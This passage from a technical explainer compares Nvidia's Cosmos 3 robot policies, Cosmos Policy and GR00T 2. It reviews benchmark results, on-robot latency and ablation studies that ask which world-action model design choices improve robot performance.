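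Cosmos 3 also encodes actions differently, using one token per time step. A chunk of 32 steps therefore takes 32 tokens, instead of the 196 in a Cosmos Policy latent frame. Each type of robot has one small layer that converts its control numbers into tokens and another that converts tokens back into control numbers. These layers start from random weights, whereas Cosmos Policy avoids adding untrained layers by copying the control numbers into latent frames.

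In the base model, each action token describes how a camera, vehicle or hand moved, and the state of any fingers or gripper. This lets Nvidia train the same model on data from robots, cars and first-person recordings of people.

Cosmos 3 can predict video from given actions, infer the actions behind a given video, or generate both together. Predicting video from actions corresponds to Cosmos Policy's world model, and generating both corresponds to its policy. None of these modes produces a value. Nvidia's Cosmos 3 robot policy generates one chunk of 32 movements and carries it out without comparing candidates.

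The published Cosmos 3 recipe includes neither value prediction nor planning mode. A developer could still use the base model to predict the results of several action chunks, but would have to supply a way to score them. That is a substantial omission because scoring was the weaker part of Cosmos Policy in the RoboCasa tests.

Nvidia's main robot comparisons for Cosmos 3 include π0.5 and DreamZero but not Cosmos Policy. The closest comparison between the two Cosmos models is on LIBERO's suite of long tasks, where the 16-billion-parameter Cosmos 3 succeeded in 97.4% of 500 attempts and Cosmos Policy had scored 97.6%. That difference could easily be due to chance, even though Cosmos 3 has eight times as many parameters.

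### Robot policies with 16 and 4 billion parameters

Nvidia made the larger policy, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy-DROID, by training the 16-billion-parameter model on 350 hours of recordings from the DROID robot arm. The software combines three camera views into one picture, with the wrist view on top and two smaller views below it, whereas Cosmos Policy gives each camera its own latent frame. The model uses this picture and the joint readings to generate 32 joint positions and a predicted video of what follows.

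The model uses four denoising steps when it controls the robot, and the software never converts the predicted video into viewable images. As in Cosmos Policy's direct mode, nothing checks the prediction before the arm moves.

The smaller policy followed on 20 July. According to its model card, NVIDIA's *Cosmos3-Edge-Policy-DROID* (2026), it has 4 billion parameters and can run on a Jetson computer mounted on the robot. Nvidia advertises control at 15 Hz, which is the number of movements the robot carries out each second, not the number of decisions the model makes. The model produces a list of 32 movements, which lasts 2.13 seconds, and only has to produce the next list before the current one runs out.

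| Jetson module | Time to generate 32 movements | Fast enough for 15 Hz? |
|---|---|---|
| AGX Thor T5000 | 1.53 s | Yes |
| AGX Thor T4000 | 2.21 s | No, but close |
| Thor T3000 (emulated) | 2.63 s | No |
| Thor T2000 | 5.20 s | No |

At 5 Hz, the same chunk of actions lasts 6.4 seconds, so all four modules are fast enough. To avoid pauses, the software has to compute the next chunk while the arm carries out the current one. On the T5000, the images used to compute that next chunk are at least 1.5 seconds old when the arm starts to follow it. The policy avoids the stop-and-go movement of Cosmos Policy on ALOHA, but it can't respond immediately when an object moves.

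Nvidia's licence for the Cosmos 3 policies permits commercial use, unlike the licence for the original Cosmos Policy checkpoints. A company may care more about this than about a small difference in benchmark scores.

### Does earlier training on actions help?

Nvidia tested this on RoboLab, a simulated benchmark with 120 tasks and three versions of each instruction, from vague to specific. It trained two copies of the 16-billion-parameter model on the DROID recordings in the same way. One copy had first gone through "mid-training", a stage in which actions from robots, vehicles, cameras and people made up a quarter of the data. The other went straight from general training on images, video and sound to DROID.

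| Policy | Vague instructions | Default instructions | Specific instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 with mid-training | 20.6% | 36.8% | 39.7% |
| Cosmos 3 without mid-training | 16.7% | 28.1% | 30.2% |
| π0.5 | 15.2% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| DreamZero | 14.9% | 25.7% | 23.9% |

The earlier figures of 28.1% and 36.8% are for the default instructions. With 10 attempts per task, the gain is far too large to plausibly be luck. The copy without mid-training did about as well as π0.5, so Cosmos 3's clear lead on RoboLab depends on mid-training.

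The gain may not have come from the action data alone, because mid-training also included 74.7 million curated video clips covering robots, driving, human activity and physics. To isolate the effect of the action data, Nvidia would have to repeat mid-training with the same clips but without that data.

A smaller test on LIBERO's long tasks suggests that mid-training mainly speeds up learning. After 500 training steps, the version with mid-training succeeded in 24.6% of attempts and the version without it in none. After 1,000 steps, the success rates were 91.4% and 73.8%. After 2,000 they were 97.4% and 95.2%, so longer training can make up for most of the missing mid-training on an easy benchmark.

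DreamZero also looks weaker on RoboLab than it did in its developers' own tests. It did no better than π0.5 with any of the three kinds of instruction. But it was ahead of π0.5 on RoboArena, where people compare two policies on real DROID robots without knowing which is which. At the end of May 2026, DreamZero had a rating of 1,732 and π0.5 had 1,555.

Cosmos 3 topped the same ranking with a rating of 1,870, but that rating was based on only 20 comparisons. Its margin of uncertainty was 122 points, larger than the model's 85-point lead over the runner-up, Spirit v1.6.

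### GR00T 2

Nvidia introduced another robot model, GR00T 2, on 9 November 2026. Nvidia's announcement, *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), calls it a world action model "built on NVIDIA Cosmos" but doesn't name the version. The most likely version is Cosmos 3, because it was the current generation at the time.

The first GR00T model, GR00T N1, was a vision-language-action (VLA) model. Kadam and Parsa describe it as using a slow vision-language model to guide a fast action module. With GR00T 2, Nvidia has moved its main line of robot policies to the same kind of model as Cosmos Policy.

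Docca reports that GR00T 2 had an average success rate of 71% across 50 tasks after one demonstration per task, and 95% after five. Kim and colleagues trained Cosmos Policy on 15 to 80 demonstrations for each ALOHA task. But GR00T 2 had a large advantage from its earlier training data, which included 100,000 hours of first-person recordings of people as well as robot data. The tasks also differed, so these figures don't measure how much better GR00T 2 is than Cosmos Policy.

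GR00T 2 completed 40 of the 50 tasks "at least once" without any demonstrations of them. That shows a wide range of skills but is weak evidence of reliability, since a task would count even if the robot succeeded only once in many attempts.

### Which design choices matter?

Most of these models differ in several ways, so you can't tell from their scores which design choice helped. Two studies from late 2026 changed one choice at a time, but neither tested Cosmos Policy.

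In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy built on the video model Wan2.2 from its pretrained weights and again from random ones. The pretrained version scored about 97.5% on LIBERO, while the version with random weights scored 71% or 84%, depending on an additional training target. This is strong evidence that pretraining matters, but not that it has to be on video.

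**Generating images.** The same study, published in October, tested whether a policy has to generate the future to learn from it. Yu and colleagues proposed a method called Just Action Models (JAM). During training, a small extra network uses the policy's internal features of the current image to predict a compressed description of the recorded future. A separate network with frozen weights supplies the correct description. After training, the researchers discard both networks and keep only the parts that produce actions.

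They compared this with Fast-WAM, built on a video model, and ImageWAM, built on an image editor. Both existing policies learn to generate the future in training but skip that step at run time. They also applied JAM to Qwen3.5-2B, a vision-language model. The table shows success on 1,506 altered tasks from LIBERO-Plus.

| Starting model | Trained on actions only | Also learns to generate the future | Also learns to predict a description of it (JAM) |
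|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 video model (Fast-WAM) | 45.6% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Ovis-U1 image editor (ImageWAM) | 61.4% | 65.3% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B vision-language model | 77.0% | Not tested | 81.1% |

Learning about the future helped in every case, and generating pictures of it was unnecessary. But the JAM scores for the video model and the image editor each come from the best of several versions trained with different targets. When the target was features from the video model itself, JAM scored 55.6%, almost the same as ordinary video training. The evidence that generating pictures is unnecessary is stronger for the image editor, where all three kinds of future target beat image generation.

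The policies built on the vision-language model and the image editor scored about a point apart, which could easily be chance. A policy can evidently become robust without starting from a video generator. The comparison doesn't show that the starting models are equally good, because the policies also differ in size and design.

Once JAM's extra network is removed, the policy can't predict the result of an action, so it can't plan as Cosmos Policy does, a limitation these scores don't reflect. The two policies that JAM replaced also don't generate the future at run time, so the LIBERO-Plus results don't show whether JAM would beat a policy that does.

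**Letting actions use the predicted future.** In *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, researchers at Samsung and several Chinese institutions compared six ways of connecting video and actions within the same framework. For two pairs of designs, the designs within each pair differed only in whether the actions could draw on the predicted video. Access to the video raised success on LIBERO-Plus by 16 and 15 points, but lowered it by 2 and 4 points on RoboCasa-GR1, which tests a simulated humanoid robot in familiar conditions.

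This fits the earlier finding that predicting the future at run time helps mainly in unfamiliar situations. The design modelled on LingBot-VA scored highest of the six on LIBERO-Plus, at 77.3%. A variant that let every action use the whole predicted video reached 79.8%. The researchers conclude that generating the video in time order helps, but that actions don't need to follow the same strict order. Cosmos Policy can't benefit from generating video in time order because it generates only one future moment.

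**What the network has to predict.** On RoboCasa-GR1, a policy trained only to imitate actions did best, and every additional prediction task made it worse. Kim and colleagues found the opposite on the original RoboCasa, where Cosmos Policy lost 18 points when it wasn't trained to predict the future state.

The amount of data may explain the conflict. RoboCasa-GR1 has 24,000 demonstrations for 24 tasks, an average of 1,000 per task, whereas Cosmos Policy had 50 per task. With so many examples, a network may learn the right movements without prediction. Kim and colleagues also tested with unfamiliar objects, where prediction is more likely to help.

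On LIBERO-Plus, learning to generate video raised the success rate from 78.0% to 81.2%. Learning to predict the result of a given action, which is what Cosmos Policy's world-model examples teach, added little. Training on all the prediction tasks from the start gave about 77%, but adding the action-related ones only in the last fifth of training gave 83.2%, the best result. Cosmos Policy trains its policy, world model and value function together throughout, so introducing the world-model examples later would be a simple change to test.

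**Compressing the images.** The Samsung-led study found that policies did better in familiar conditions when the compressor encoded several frames together, and better in unfamiliar ones when it encoded each frame separately. Cosmos Policy falls somewhere between, because each latent frame shows one moment but its video compressor still carries some information from one image to the next. Having one moment per latent frame may help explain why it is more robust than Fast-WAM.

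The researchers repeated a few of these comparisons on recordings from real DROID robots. Connecting the actions to the predicted video and adding video generation to imitation each reduced the squared error in predicted actions by about 9%. No robot carried out those actions, so the test doesn't show how much either choice would raise real success rates.
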